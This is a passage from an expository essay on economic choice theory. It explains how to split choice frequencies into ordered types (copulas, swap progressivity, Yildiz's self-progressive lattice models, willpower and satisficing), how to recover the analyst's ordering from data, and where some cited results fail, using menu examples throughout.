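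Unlike the uniqueness proof, less-is-more needs an ordering that applies across sets, because it compares choices from different sets. If the analyst's ordering changes with the menu, she has to say which version she uses to judge whether the choice from the smaller set is better.

### When 30% switch, and when 90% do

Suppose that when people choose between b and c, 70% choose b and 30% choose c. When a is added, nobody chooses it, but b's share falls to 40% and c's rises to 60%. How many people change their choice when a is added?

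If the analyst ranks b above c in both sets, b covers the segment from 0 to 0.7 in the pair and from 0 to 0.4 in the full set. People between 0 and 0.4 choose b from both sets, the 30% between 0.4 and 0.7 switch from b to c, and the rest choose c from both.

Now suppose the analyst ranks b above c in the pair but c above b in the full set. The segments for the pair stay the same, but in the full set c comes first and takes the segment from 0 to 0.6. People between 0 and 0.6 switch from b to c. Those between 0.6 and 0.7 choose b both times, and the remaining 30% switch from c to b, so 90% of people change their choice.

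The memory example gives a possible reason for reversing the ordering. Here b is the trattoria, c is the noodle bar and a is the pizzeria. The second pair of orderings ranks the restaurants by how easily they come to mind, so the trattoria falls below the noodle bar when the pizzeria opens. Under this pair, 60% of people always go to the more memorable of the trattoria and the noodle bar, and 30% to the less memorable one. Under the first pair, which might rank the restaurants by quality, 40% always go to the better of the two and 30% to the worse.

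Each representation is unique given its orderings, and both reproduce the frequencies exactly, so the frequencies give no reason to prefer either. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu present uniqueness as a help to policy makers, who can calculate how a policy affects each type and then add up the effects. In this example, those effects depend heavily on the orderings. Suppose b really is better for everyone, and a regulator is considering removing a. In both representations, removing a would raise the share of people who choose b by 30 points. But it would make 30% of people better off and nobody worse off in the first representation, and 60% better off and 30% worse off in the second.

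The direct way to find out is to watch the same people choose from both sets. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu examined such data from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which people chose among four schedules of payments over time. The choice types could be put in a single order, although the analysis left out types that accounted for less than 3% of the data. This is some evidence that ordered types are realistic when the options have an obvious order. We can't infer from it whether the same is true when a third option changes the preference ordering.

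### How choices from different menus go together

Chambers, Masatlioglu and Yildiz (2025), in *Ordered Probabilistic Choice*, explain both results using *copulas*, which statisticians use to describe how random variables depend on each other. A mixture of choice types is a joint distribution over the choices from all the sets, and the observed frequencies are its marginal distributions. From these we know how common each choice is, but not how choices from different sets are related, which a copula specifies.

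Number the choice sets from 1 to n, and write P_i(x) for the probability that someone chooses x or a lower-ranked option from set i. Take a type that chooses s_1 from the first set, s_2 from the second, and so on. A copula C gives the total weight of the types that never choose higher than this one as

C(P_1(s_1), P_2(s_2), …, P_n(s_n)).

Doing this for every type determines all the weights, so each copula gives exactly one representation of any frequencies. Conversely, Abe Sklar's 1959 theorem implies that every representation comes from some copula.

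Every copula lies between two limits, the *Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds*:

max(u_1 + … + u_n + 1 − n, 0) ≤ C(u_1, …, u_n) ≤ min(u_1, …, u_n).

The upper bound holds because the people who do several things can't outnumber those who do the least common of them. With two things, the lower bound holds because if the shares of people who do each add up to more than 100%, some people must do both. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) uses the two-event bounds to limit how many people could choose one option at one set of prices and another at a different set, then tightens the limits using revealed preference.

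The progressive representation comes from the upper bound. In the example with b and c, suppose that b ranks above c in both sets. The shares who choose c are 0.3 and 0.6, so under the upper bound 30% choose c both times and another 30% switch. Under the lower bound, nobody chooses c both times, because 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 is negative, and 90% switch. With two choice sets, reversing the ordering in one of them therefore has the same effect as replacing the upper bound with the lower bound. The frequencies allow no fewer than 30% and no more than 90% to switch.

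The ordered representation is also biased, because it gives the largest weight of any representation that fits to people who always choose the top option in the analyst's ordering. In the willpower example, half the customers always chose the best available dish by u, which is the most the frequencies allow. Other mixes that reproduce the same table contain no such customers. For instance, those who take salad over cake might be exactly the ones who don't take salad from the full menu. An analyst who assumes ordered types will therefore never underestimate how many people choose perfectly by that ordering, and may greatly overestimate it.

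Any fixed copula gives a unique representation, and most copulas don't order the types, so Chambers and colleagues conclude that ordering is not the main reason for uniqueness. The simplest alternative to ordering is to assume that a person's choice from one set is independent of her choices from the others. The weight of a type is then the product of the probabilities of its choices, and the analyst doesn't need an ordering. The table compares the results for b and c.

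| Choice from the pair, then from all three | b above c in both | Order reversed when a is present | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, b | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| b, c | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| c, b | 0% | 30% | 12% |
| c, c | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| Total who switch | 30% | 90% | 54% |

Independence describes most people poorly, since someone's choice from a pair usually helps predict her choice from a larger set. But assuming it also gives a unique representation, so uniqueness is easy to get and is a weak argument for any particular model. In Fishburn's example, assuming that a customer's taste in main dishes is unrelated to her taste in desserts would select a single population, with a quarter of the customers having each of the four rankings.

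With more than two choice sets, the lower bound is generally not a copula, so it can't represent all frequencies. Chambers and colleagues show that it corresponds to a *1-mistake model*, in which everyone tries to follow the same ordering and each person fails to choose the best option from at most one set. The probabilities of a mistake in the different sets therefore can't add up to more than one. If their sum is at most one, each type with a mistake has a weight equal to the observed probability of that mistake, and everyone else always chooses the best option.

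In the example with b and c, suppose b is the best option in both sets. The mistake probabilities, 30% and 60%, add up to 90%, so the model fits. It gives the same representation as reversing the ordering did, although here the ordering is fixed and the types don't form a line. The willpower frequencies don't fit. Ranked by u, the mistakes add up to 50% for salad and cake, 20% for the sandwich and cake, and 50% for the full menu, for a total of 120%, so some customers must have made more than one mistake. An analyst can therefore use choice frequencies to reject the 1-mistake model, which isn't possible with the progressive model.

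### All the mixes that fit

An analyst with no good reason to choose a particular copula can look for every mix of types that fits the frequencies. Caradonna and Turansick show how to find these mixes using a *Ryser swap*, which creates two new types by exchanging two types' choices from a single choice set and leaving their other choices unchanged. Moving equal weight from the original two types to the two new ones doesn't affect the frequencies, because both pairs make the same choices from each set. They prove that any two mixes with the same frequencies differ only by a combination of such swaps.

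In the example with b and c, one swap is enough to turn the representation in which 30% switch into one in which 90% do. A group of people who choose b both times, making up 30% of the population, exchange their choices from the full set with an equally large group who choose c both times. Half of these people now switch from b to c and half from c to b, which adds 60% to the original 30%. Smaller swaps give every figure in between.

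When all types have fixed preferences, a swap must leave each person with a consistent ranking. It therefore applies to two rankings that have the same options in the top k places, and it exchanges the order of everything below them. Fishburn's example is such a swap, since abcd and badc have the same two dishes at the top. With four options, there are six ways to choose the top two and one swap for each. These six swaps account for the difference between the 23 unknown shares and the 17 independent numbers. With more options, getting from one mix to another can take several swaps.

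Once all the swaps are known, we can calculate the highest and lowest share that any group could have. Caradonna and Turansick get the range of 25% to 62.5% for suburban commuters this way. They also propose a rule for ordering preferences, *swap progressivity*, that selects exactly one mix of fixed preferences whenever at least one such mix fits the frequencies. If there is a single-crossing mix, the rule selects it. For the first lunch table, it selects the three rankings that generated the data and excludes the customers with cyclic choices.

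An ordered mix is always a corner of the set of mixes that fit, meaning that it isn't an average of two others. With b and c, all the possible mixes lie on a line between the one where 30% switch and the one where 90% do, and the two pairs of orderings give the two ends. Likewise, if the analyst orders the voters' policies by cost, the single-crossing mix has 62.5% suburban commuters when bike lanes cost more than congestion pricing, and 25% when they cost less. A politician who wants to know how many voters her policy would help would get either the highest or the lowest possible answer, depending only on which of two other policies is more expensive.

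## Which choice models contain their own ordered representations

For a given family of orderings, any choice frequencies have exactly one ordered representation, but it may use types that the analyst has ruled out. Suppose half the lunch counter's customers have the ranking sandwich ≻ salad ≻ cake and half have cake ≻ salad ≻ sandwich. An analyst who believes that everyone has a fixed preference orders the dishes by healthiness and applies the procedure. In the resulting representation, half the customers have the ranking cake ≻ sandwich ≻ salad and the other half choose as the diner does. The analyst's model fits the data but excludes the diner, since no fixed preference explains her choices.

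A *choice model* is the set of choice functions that an analyst considers possible. Yildiz calls a model *self-progressive* if, for any mixture of its choice functions, the ordered representation of the resulting choice frequencies uses only choice functions from the model.

### Joins and meets

The *join* of two choice functions c and c′, written c ∨ c′, picks from every choice set whichever of their choices is higher in >_S. Their *meet*, c ∧ c′, picks the lower one. In the example above, the diner is the join of the two rankings that generated the data, and the customer with cake ≻ sandwich ≻ salad is their meet. When two choice functions are comparable, their join is the higher of the two and their meet is the lower.

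A model is a *lattice* if it contains the join and the meet of every two of its choice functions. Yildiz's main theorem is that a model is self-progressive if and only if it is a lattice. An analyst can therefore test for self-progressiveness by checking pairs of choice functions instead of all the data the model could produce. If a model fails, the analyst can repair it by adding missing joins and meets until none are missing, or by removing choice functions until the model contains the join and meet of every remaining pair.

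Less-is-more is the condition that Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu use for people who choose worse from longer menus. Customers who always overlook salad satisfy it, and so do customers who always overlook the sandwich, but a population of both fails the test for an ordered less-is-more representation. The theorem explains that this happens because the meet of the two types violates less-is-more. The meet chooses the sandwich from the full menu but cake when the only options are the sandwich and cake. Under a fixed ordering, the join of two less-is-more types always satisfies the condition, but the meet may not, so less-is-more is not a self-progressive model.

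### Why the test works

To prove one direction, suppose a self-progressive model contains c and c′, and half of a population chooses according to each. From any set where the two differ, half the population takes the higher option and half the lower. The procedure therefore assigns the higher option to everyone in the first half of the interval and the lower option to everyone in the second half. The resulting types are c ∨ c′ and c ∧ c′, so the model must contain both.

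For the other direction, suppose the model is a lattice and a mixture of its members produced the frequencies. Let c be the choice function that the procedure assigns to some point r between 0 and 1. We need to show that c belongs to the model.

For any two choice sets S and T, let c pick x from S and y from T. Because r lies in the segment for x, more than 1 − r of the population chooses x or something lower from S. Because r also lies in the segment for y, at least r of the population chooses y or something higher from T. These shares add up to more than one, so someone in the original population, with choice function p, does both. By the same reasoning, someone with choice function q chooses x or something higher from S and y or something lower from T. The model also contains a choice function f that picks x from S and a choice function g that picks y from T, because some people chose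 each of these options.

- f ∨ p picks x from S, and y or something higher from T.
- g ∨ q picks y from T, and x or something higher from S.
- The meet of these two picks x from S and y from T, just as c does.

So for any two sets, some member of the model agrees with c on both. For any three sets, there are then three members that each agree with c on a different pair. On each set, at least two of these members make the same choice as c, so a choice function that always takes the middle of their three choices agrees with c on all three sets. The model contains this function because it can be built from joins and meets, as (c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₃) ∨ (c₂ ∧ c₃). The same step extends the agreement from three sets to four, and so on until it covers every set.

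Like the uniqueness proofs, this argument only compares options within a single set, so the theorem holds for any family of orderings.

### The same model under two orderings

However, whether a particular model passes can depend on how the ordering changes. In the earlier example, people choose from {b, c} and then from {a, b, c}, and nobody takes a. The pair [x, y] denotes someone who chooses x from the first set and y from the second. If the analyst believes that adding a changes nobody's choice, the model contains only [b, b] and [c, c].

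If b ranks above c in both sets, [b, b] is the join and [c, c] is the meet, so the model passes. If the ordering reverses when a is present, c ranks above b in the larger set. The join then takes b from the pair and c from the larger set, giving [b, c], and the meet is [c, b]. Neither is in the model, so it fails.

This failure can badly mislead the analyst. Suppose 60% of people are [b, b] and 40% are [c, c]. Under the reversed ordering, the procedure returns 40% [b, c], 20% [b, b] and 40% [c, b]. In that representation, 80% of people change their choice when a appears, although nobody actually does.

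By contrast, a model that contains only [b, c] and [c, b] passes only when the ordering reverses. A model with all four types passes under every ordering, because the join and meet of any two types are also in the model. Adding only [b, c] to the original model isn't enough, because the reversed ordering also requires [c, b].

The same is true of the willpower types. If we rank the dishes by u on every menu, the customers with w = 1, 2 and 3 are all comparable, so they form a lattice. If the analyst again moves the sandwich above salad on the full menu only, the join of w = 3 and w = 2 is the diner with the squared temptation cost, whose choices no constant stock of willpower can produce. With this ordering and the earlier willpower frequencies, the procedure assigns 30% of customers to her type and nobody to w = 2. It assigns another 30% to a type that chooses cake over salad but chooses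 salad from the full menu, which is also impossible with constant willpower.

### Models that pass under every ordering

An analyst who isn't sure how the ordering shifts may want a model that contains its own ordered representations whatever the ordering is. Yildiz calls such a model *universally self-progressive*. A model has this property exactly when it contains every choice function that copies one member of the model in some choice sets and another member in the rest.

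Joins and meets are mixes of this kind, so a model that contains all the mixes must pass. If some mix is missing, the analyst can choose an ordering for each set that puts the mix's choice at the top. The missing mix is then the join of the two functions it combines, so the model fails.

A universally self-progressive model therefore amounts to a list of permitted options for each choice set. A person may take any permitted option from any set, and her choice from one set puts no restriction on her choice from another. Yildiz expresses this with set-contingent utilities. The model is universally self-progressive exactly when, for some U, it consists of all the choice functions that maximise

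Σ U(c(S), S),

where the sum runs over the choice sets. To go from the lists to the sum, let U be 1 for permitted options and 0 for the others. To go back, note that one can maximise the sum separately in each set, so the permitted options are those that tie for the highest U there.

Yildiz suggests that U could include temptation costs, the cost of finding an option on the menu, or concerns about self-image. But everyone in such a model has the same U, and people differ only in how they break ties. In the earlier example of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, salad, the sandwich and cake scored 10, 8 and 3, with no ties, so the model contains a single choice function. If people feel temptation to different degrees, each person needs a different U, and the result about universal models doesn't cover that case.

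Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's multiple rationales give a universal model. Suppose a customer takes the best dish from each menu according to either salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake or cake ≻ sandwich ≻ salad, and can switch freely between the two orderings from one menu to the next. She can take either dish from each pair, and salad or cake from the full menu, so the model has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 choice functions. If the analyst needed to satisfy only one family of orderings, two fixed preferences would require at most two additions, their join and their meet.

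Not every universal model has this form. A model containing only the diner is universal, since it has nothing to mix, but it is not a multiple-rationale model. A ranking that puts the sandwich first on the full menu also puts it above salad, so any multiple-rationale model that includes the diner must also include someone who chooses the sandwich over salad when those are the only options.

If the model allows any fixed preference, the requirement removes all content from the model. Every option in every set is ranked first by some fixed preference, so every option is permitted everywhere. If the data cover all the choice sets, the analyst must admit every choice function, which raises the number from 6 to 24 at the lunch counter and from 24 to 20,736 with four dishes. The requirement adds nothing when the data come from sets that don't overlap, such as one menu of main dishes and another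 of desserts, because every choice function on such data already fits a fixed preference.

Ordinary self-progressive models can link choices across sets. Yildiz proves that each of them consists of the choice functions that maximise some value function V, over a suitable collection of choice functions, where V satisfies

V(c ∨ c′) + V(c ∧ c′) ≥ V(c) + V(c′).

Functions with this property are *supermodular*, meaning that improving one's choices from some sets is worth at least as much when one's choices from the other sets are already better. For example, suppose people value making the same choice twice, so V is 1 for [b, b] and [c, c] and 0 for the two types who switch. V is supermodular if b ranks above c in both sets, but not if the ordering reverses in the larger set. In that case, the join and meet of [b, b] and [c, c] have a total value of 0, while [b, b] and [c, c] have a total value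 of 2.

### People who differ in more than one way

Single-crossing preferences, like the willpower types, can be ordered along a single line, and any such ordering is a lattice. But a lattice can also include preferences that can't be ranked against each other, which matters because people often differ in more than one trait.

In Fishburn's example, four dishes are ranked a, b, c, d from highest to lowest, and the model contains the preferences abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. Customers may therefore differ in their taste for main dishes (a and b) and in their taste for desserts (c and d). The customers with abdc and bacd aren't comparable, because one chooses the better main dish and the other the better dessert. Their join is abcd and their meet is badc. Both are in the model, so it is self-progressive. These four preferences are a counterexample to Yildiz's claim that a lattice of fixed preferences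 must be a line when the data cover every set and one ordering applies throughout.

The people in a self-progressive model may also have rankings that change with the menu, even when the analyst's ordering is fixed. In one of Yildiz's examples, each person chooses according to a possibly faulty preference, which may get worse but never better as the menu grows. The possible preferences are single-crossing, so they can be ordered from most to least accurate. Suppose that at the lunch counter they are salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake, sandwich ≻ salad ≻ cake and sandwich ≻ cake ≻ salad. The model then has five choice functions. Three have a fixed preference, and the other two are those of the diner with the squared cost and the diner with w = 2. The model is a lattice because the join of two people uses the more accurate of their preferences on each menu, and that preference also never improves as the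 menu grows.

A model with two traits is easy to check incorrectly. In Yildiz's similarity-based example, a person chooses between two lotteries that each pay a prize with some probability. She treats two numbers as similar if they differ by less than ε and as different if they differ by more than δ, where δ is at least as large as ε. If the prizes are similar and the probabilities are different, she takes the lottery with the higher probability. If the probabilities are similar and the prizes are different, she takes the one with the higher prize. Otherwise she takes the one with the higher expected payoff, which is also how the analyst orders the lotteries.

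Yildiz states that this model is a lattice, but two choosers can lack a meet, as when one has ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.5 and the other has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2.

| Lotteries (prize, probability) | Higher expected payoff | ε = 0.3, δ = 0.5 | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.40) or (0.05, 1) | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.05, 1) | (0.30, 0.40) |
| (0.10, 0.75) or (0.05, 1) | (0.10, 0.75) | (0.10, 0.75) | (0.05, 1) |

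The meet selects the certain prize in both rows. In the top row, this requires an ε above 0.25, because the prizes differ by 0.25. In the bottom row, it requires a δ below 0.25, because the probabilities differ by 0.25. No agent in the model can satisfy both conditions.

### Thresholds that vary with the menu

Satisficing is a more useful case for orderings that depend on the choice set. In Yildiz's version, everyone has the same preference ≻\*, but people consider different parts of a menu S. Suppose >_S ranks the options in S by how easily they come to mind. Each person has a threshold option in S, considers every option ranked at least as high, and picks the one she likes best from those.

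Lowering the threshold lets in more options, so by ≻\* her choice can only improve or stay the same. If we compare people by ≻\*, the join therefore uses the lower of two people's thresholds in every set, and the meet uses the higher. Yildiz reverses these, which is correct if we compare people by >_S, because an option that only the lower threshold lets in comes to mind less easily than anything above the higher one. The two comparisons put people in opposite orders but lead to the same ordered representation.

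The model must also allow the combinations of thresholds that joins and meets create. Suppose one person has a low threshold on short menus and a high one on long menus, while another has the reverse. Their join has a low threshold on both, so a model that allows only these two people may not contain its own ordered representations.

The simplest solution is to allow every combination, which makes the model universally self-progressive. But the model may then no longer rule anything out. Suppose cake comes to mind first at the lunch counter, then the sandwich, then salad, and everyone likes the dishes in the opposite order. Each dish on every menu is then chosen at some threshold, so all 24 choice functions are possible. The model excludes an option only when something people like more also comes to mind more easily.

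In the restaurant example, people recall the trattoria before the noodle bar when only those two are open, but after it when the pizzeria is open too. Since everyone likes the trattoria best, nobody in the threshold model goes to the noodle bar when only those two are open, though some people may when all three are. This rules out half of the 24 choice functions. If people recalled the noodle bar first in both cases, the model would allow all 24.

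Limited willpower is a special case in which the thresholds depend on temptation v, but the comparison between people depends on commitment utility u. A person's threshold is the least tempting dish they have enough willpower to choose, so more willpower lowers it.

A model can let willpower vary with the menu and still rule out some choices. Suppose a person's w may fall but never rise as the menu grows, perhaps because a longer menu is more tiring. On each menu, the join of two people has the greater of their levels of willpower, and the meet has the lesser. Both levels still never rise as the menu grows, so the model is self-progressive when we rank the dishes by u. With the lunch counter's values of u and v, it allows 11 of the 24 choice functions. They include the choices of the diner with the squared cost, who now has w = 3 for the pairs and w = 2 for the full menu. The model isn't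 universal, because it excludes someone who takes salad from the full menu but cake when the only options are salad and cake, since she would need more willpower on the longer menu.

### The smallest extension of fixed preferences

An analyst who wants to keep all the fixed preferences and has one ordering for every set needs to add far less than universality requires. Let > rank the options by their true value, which people may misjudge. Yildiz shows that there is a unique smallest self-progressive model that contains every fixed preference, and that a choice function c belongs to it exactly when it satisfies two axioms for every set S and every option x in it:

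- θ1: if c(S) > x, then c(S \ x) ≥ c(S). Removing something worse than the person's choice never makes her choose worse.
- θ2: if x > c(S), then c(S) ≥ c(S \ x). Removing something better than her choice never makes her choose better.

When we rank the lunch counter's dishes by healthiness, the axioms allow 12 of the 24 choice functions.

| Choice from the full menu | What the axioms require from the pairs | Choice functions |
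|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad whenever it is available | 2 |
| Sandwich | Nothing | 8 |
| Cake | Cake whenever it is available | 2 |

Six of the twelve are the fixed preferences. Taking joins and meets of those six gives four more, and taking joins and meets again gives the last two. In all six additions, the person chooses the sandwich from the full menu. These additions include the diner with the squared cost and the diner with w = 2.

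Yildiz interprets the axioms as an explanation of choice overload. A longer menu makes it harder to choose well but may also contain better options, and the axioms separate these two effects. In four of the six additional choice functions, adding cake to a menu of salad and the sandwich moves the person from salad to the sandwich, which fits this interpretation. In the other two, and in two of those four, adding salad to a menu of the sandwich and cake moves her from cake to the sandwich, which looks more like a preference for compromise than like overload. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either interpretation, because the model contains whatever an ordered description of fixed preferences requires.

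The axioms have a counterpart for choice frequencies. For any option y, the share of people who choose y or something better must not fall when the analyst removes an option worse than y or adds one better than y. In the earlier example, adding option a cuts the share of b from 70% to 40%, although nobody chooses a. These frequencies fit the model if b is the best of the three options and a is the worst. They don't fit if a is better than b and b is better than c, because adding an option better than b has then reduced the share of people who choose b or better.

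The result depends on using the same ordering for every set. If the analyst moves the sandwich above salad on the full menu only, the smallest extension has 14 choice functions instead of 12. For example, the join of salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake and sandwich ≻ salad ≻ cake is now the choice function of the diner with the squared cost. The axioms above exclude their meet, which selects the sandwich from the pair but salad from the full menu.

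### Choosing between two sandwich shops

Yildiz cites Chernev and Hamilton's *Assortment Size and Option Attractiveness in Consumer Choice Among Retailers* (2009) as evidence about choice overload. They studied how the quality of the options affects whether people prefer a shop with a small or large selection. MarketingProfs' *Small quantity then I expect quality* describes one of their experiments, in which people at a seminar could order lunch from a shop with 9 sandwiches or one with 38. When told that both shops had low ratings, 13.3% of participants picked the one with 9 sandwiches, compared with 40% when told that both had high ratings.

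Yildiz links θ1 to the greater appeal of the small selection when the options are good, and θ2 to its lesser appeal when they are poor. The link is loose because the axioms restrict choices *from* a menu, while the participants chose *between* menus. Someone might avoid the larger shop because she expects its size to make her choose badly, or because she would choose just as well there but find it tiring.

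The review *Product Assortment and Consumer Choice* (2012) explains the finding without assuming that people make mistakes. When all the sandwiches are good, the best of 38 is probably not much better than the best of 9, so the larger selection has less of an advantage. When most are poor, a larger selection matters more because it improves the odds of finding a good one. The review also reports that attractive options can lead people to prefer the smaller selection, although in the sandwich experiment most people in both groups chose the shop with more sandwiches.

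To test the axioms themselves, an experimenter would need a ranking of the sandwiches by value and a record of what the same people order before and after the shop removes one. If someone switched from her usual sandwich to a worse one after the shop dropped a sandwich inferior to her usual one, she would violate θ1, however she felt about long menus.

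## Can the ordering itself be recovered from choices?

Before splitting choice frequencies into ordered types, an analyst has to decide how to order the options in every choice set. Prices and insurance deductibles have an obvious order. An ordering by temptation or memorability is harder to find, especially if it changes from one choice set to the next, so it would be useful to be able to infer it from people's choices.

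### Every ordering fits

The procedure that constructs the types works for any frequencies and any family of orderings, so frequencies alone can't rule out a family or favor one over another.

The number of families grows very quickly with the number of options. Four options form six pairs, four sets of three and one full set, so there are 2⁶ × 6⁴ × 24 = 1,990,656 ways to order them set by set.

| Options | Sets of two or more | Single orderings | Families of orderings |
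|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 11 | 24 | 1,990,656 |

Four options allow up to 995,328 representations if each choice set can have its own ordering, but at most 12 if the analyst uses one ordering for every set. Both counts are halved because reversing every ordering at once gives the same representation.

The popularity of the options on each menu can also mislead. Suppose 30% of the lunch counter's customers have the ranking salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake, 40% have sandwich ≻ salad ≻ cake, and 30% have cake ≻ salad ≻ sandwich. When salad and the sandwich are the only dishes, 60% choose salad and 40% choose the sandwich. When cake is added, the sandwich leads salad by 40% to 30%, even though nobody's ranking has changed, because everyone who switches to cake had chosen salad.

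### What less-is-more reveals

An analyst can learn about the ordering only by restricting the types. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu assume a single ordering for all sets and restrict the types to less-is-more, under which people choose at least as well from a smaller set if it still contains what they chose from the larger one. U-regularity is the exact test for less-is-more types under a given ordering, so an analyst can use it to compare candidate orderings. In one of their examples, an observer believes that people differ in how much they care about the environment, but doesn't know whether to rank policies by carbon emissions or by sustainability. If only one ranking passes the test, she can discard the other.

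An analyst with no candidate ordering to test can start from failures of ordinary regularity. If y has a larger share in some set containing x than in the pair {x, y}, then x must rank above y. If y ranked above x, the share choosing y or better from the pair would be y's share, and U-regularity would not allow y a higher share in the larger set. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu find two other patterns that reveal part of the ordering. If the inferences form a cycle, no single ordering fits the choices.

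In the willpower frequencies, nobody takes the sandwich when the only alternative is salad, but 30% take it from the full menu. Salad must therefore rank above the sandwich, which leaves three orderings. Ranking cake between them fails the test, because 70% choose cake or the higher-ranked salad from the full menu, but only 20% choose cake when the only alternative is the sandwich.

The other two orderings pass. Salad > sandwich > cake, the ordering by u, recovers the three willpower types. Under cake > salad > sandwich, 20% of customers choose like people with w = 3, instead of 50%, and 60% belong to types that no constant stock of willpower can produce.

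Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu prove that the ordering is unique if the frequencies also meet two further conditions.

- People sometimes choose every option from every set that contains it, and no option has exactly the same share in two different sets.
- Among any three options, the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked each do at least as well in one of their pairs as they do when all three are available.

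The second condition is one of two that characterise people who make *no simple mistakes*. Such people never choose an option from a set of three if they would reject it in pairwise choices against each of the other two.

The willpower frequencies satisfy the second condition under both orderings, but not the first. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu point out that no finite data set could reject the first condition. But relying on that condition can make the recovered ordering sensitive to small changes in the frequencies. If cake were chosen from the full menu 21% of the time and the sandwich 29%, only salad > sandwich > cake would pass the test. If cake were chosen 19% of the time and the sandwich 31%, only cake > salad > sandwich would. A sampling error of one percentage point could therefore determine whether the analyst ranks cake worst or best.

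Testing less-is-more requires data on what the same people choose from many sets. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu used the payment-schedule data from Manzini and Mariotti's *Two-Stage Boundedly Rational Choice Procedures* and found that all the types they considered in one of the data sets satisfied less-is-more. This is encouraging, but the schedules have a natural order by present value, so there was little doubt about the ordering. In the paper that replaced *Two-Stage Boundedly Rational Choice Procedures*, Manzini and Mariotti report that menu effects caused more of the irrational behavior in their experiment than cycles of choice did.

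### One option between two others

Yildiz works from people's choice functions instead of frequencies. The types must satisfy the two axioms of the smallest self-progressive extension of fixed preferences, again with the same ordering for every set. Suppose someone picks y from a set S, but picks x when z is removed. The first axiom implies that x is better than y if z is worse than y, and the second implies that x is worse than y if z is better, so y lies between x and z in both cases.

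With three dishes, one person's choices can reveal the ordering except for its direction. The diner with the squared temptation cost chooses the sandwich from the full menu and salad when cake is removed, so the sandwich must rank between salad and cake. The ordering is therefore either salad > sandwich > cake or the reverse. Adding cake to the menu moves her to a worse dish under the first ordering and to a better one under the second.

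No further choices can settle which is right, because reversing the ordering turns each axiom into the other. The analyst needs outside information, such as the fact that salad is healthier than cake.

Customers with fixed preferences reveal nothing about the ordering, since removing a dish they didn't choose never changes their choice. Other customers' choices can contradict the diner's. Suppose someone takes salad from the full menu, but the sandwich when the cake is gone. Her choices put salad between the sandwich and cake, while the diner's put the sandwich in the middle, so no single ordering fits both. Both customers could still belong to the same self-progressive model if its ordering ranked the sandwich above salad on the full menu only. The contradiction rules out a single ordering, but doesn't identify which family of orderings should replace it.

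With more options, Yildiz gives three conditions that the inferences must satisfy.

- Among any three options, at most one lies between the other two.
- If y lies between x and z, and z lies between x and w, then w does not lie between x and y.
- Suppose y lies between x and z, and the choices also reveal a middle option among x, y and w and among y, z and w. Then y lies between x and w or between z and w, but not both.

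Any model that fits a single ordering satisfies all three conditions. Yildiz also states the converse, that some ordering fits whenever the conditions hold, but this is false when there are many options. Suppose nine options are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and people's choices reveal only a middle option in each of twelve groups of three: the rows, the columns and the six diagonals that wrap around the edges. Any two groups share at most one option, so the three conditions hold whichever options are in the middle. There are 3¹² = 531,441 ways to choose the middle options. An ordering and its reverse give the same middle options, so the orderings of nine options can produce at most 9!/2 = 181,440 of these patterns. Most of the patterns therefore fit no ordering.

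Such patterns can arise from actual choice functions. Suppose someone ranks x first and y second when z is unavailable, swaps those two when z is available, and always ranks everything else below them in a fixed order. Their choices reveal only that y lies between x and z. A population with one such person for each middle option can therefore reveal any collection of middle options.

Yildiz's uniqueness result also holds in only one direction. If the choices reveal a middle option in every group of three, and the third condition holds, the ordering is unique up to reversal. But it can also be unique when the choices reveal a middle option in only some of the groups. For example, if y lies between x and z, and z lies between y and w, the only possible orderings of the four are x, y, z, w and its reverse, even if the choices reveal no middle option among x, y and w.

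### Following people from menu to menu

Both methods compare a person's choice from a large set with her choice from a smaller one, so they need one ordering that covers both. If the ordering may change with the set, records of individual choices can still narrow down the possible families. Suppose an analyst follows the willpower customers from menu to menu and sees exactly three types, with w = 1, 2 and 3. Only 4 of the 48 families make all three types comparable. In two of them, the full menu has the order salad > sandwich > cake, and cake ranks last in both of its pairs. These two differ only in how they rank salad against the sandwich when those are the only dishes, which doesn't matter because everyone then takes salad. The other two are the reverses of these.

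Individual records can also show that the ordering changes. In the earlier example, where either 30% or 90% of people switch between b and c, records of people switching in each direction would rule out ranking b above c in both sets. If the records also included some people who always choose b and others who always choose c, no family would make all the types comparable.

An analyst with complete records for everyone can find the types without an ordering. If she has records for only a small group, she could use them to find the orderings, then apply those orderings to frequencies from the whole population, provided she has reason to think the same orderings hold there. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu note that Dardanoni and colleagues have studied how to identify preferences and cognitive limits when the analyst can observe the mixture of choice functions directly.

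### Deriving the ordering from a cost

A theory of how people differ can also supply the ordering. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu consider people who share a utility u but differ in their costs, which depend on the choice set. The types are comparable if moving from a lower-ranked option to a higher-ranked one adds less cost for higher types than for lower types. They state this condition for a single ordering, but it also works when the ordering changes from set to set, because it compares options only within a set.

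If people differ only in a number α that multiplies a common cost k(x, S), those with a higher α never choose a more costly option from S than those with a lower α. The analyst can therefore order the options in each set from least to most costly.

This is the ordering by v on every menu, whether the model has a linear cost, a convex cost or a craving. That holds even though adding cake changes the costs and may reverse a person's own ranking.

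The ordering can change if dishes differ in their susceptibility to temptation, as in the example by Gul and Pesendorfer. Suppose v is still 0 for salad, 1 for the sandwich and 3 for cake, and susceptibility is 1 for salad and 2 for the sandwich. Without cake, salad has a cost of 1 and the sandwich has a cost of 0. Adding cake raises these costs to 3 and 4, so salad and the sandwich swap places in the ordering.

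Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Random Utility Models with Ordered Types and Domains*, also let the types order the options, but through their utilities. They study menus on which higher types choose higher options, without requiring data from every menu or assuming a particular distribution of types. In one example, the types differ in risk aversion and the higher types choose safer lotteries. If greater risk aversion can move people from one lottery to another but never back, those two lotteries keep the same order on every menu.

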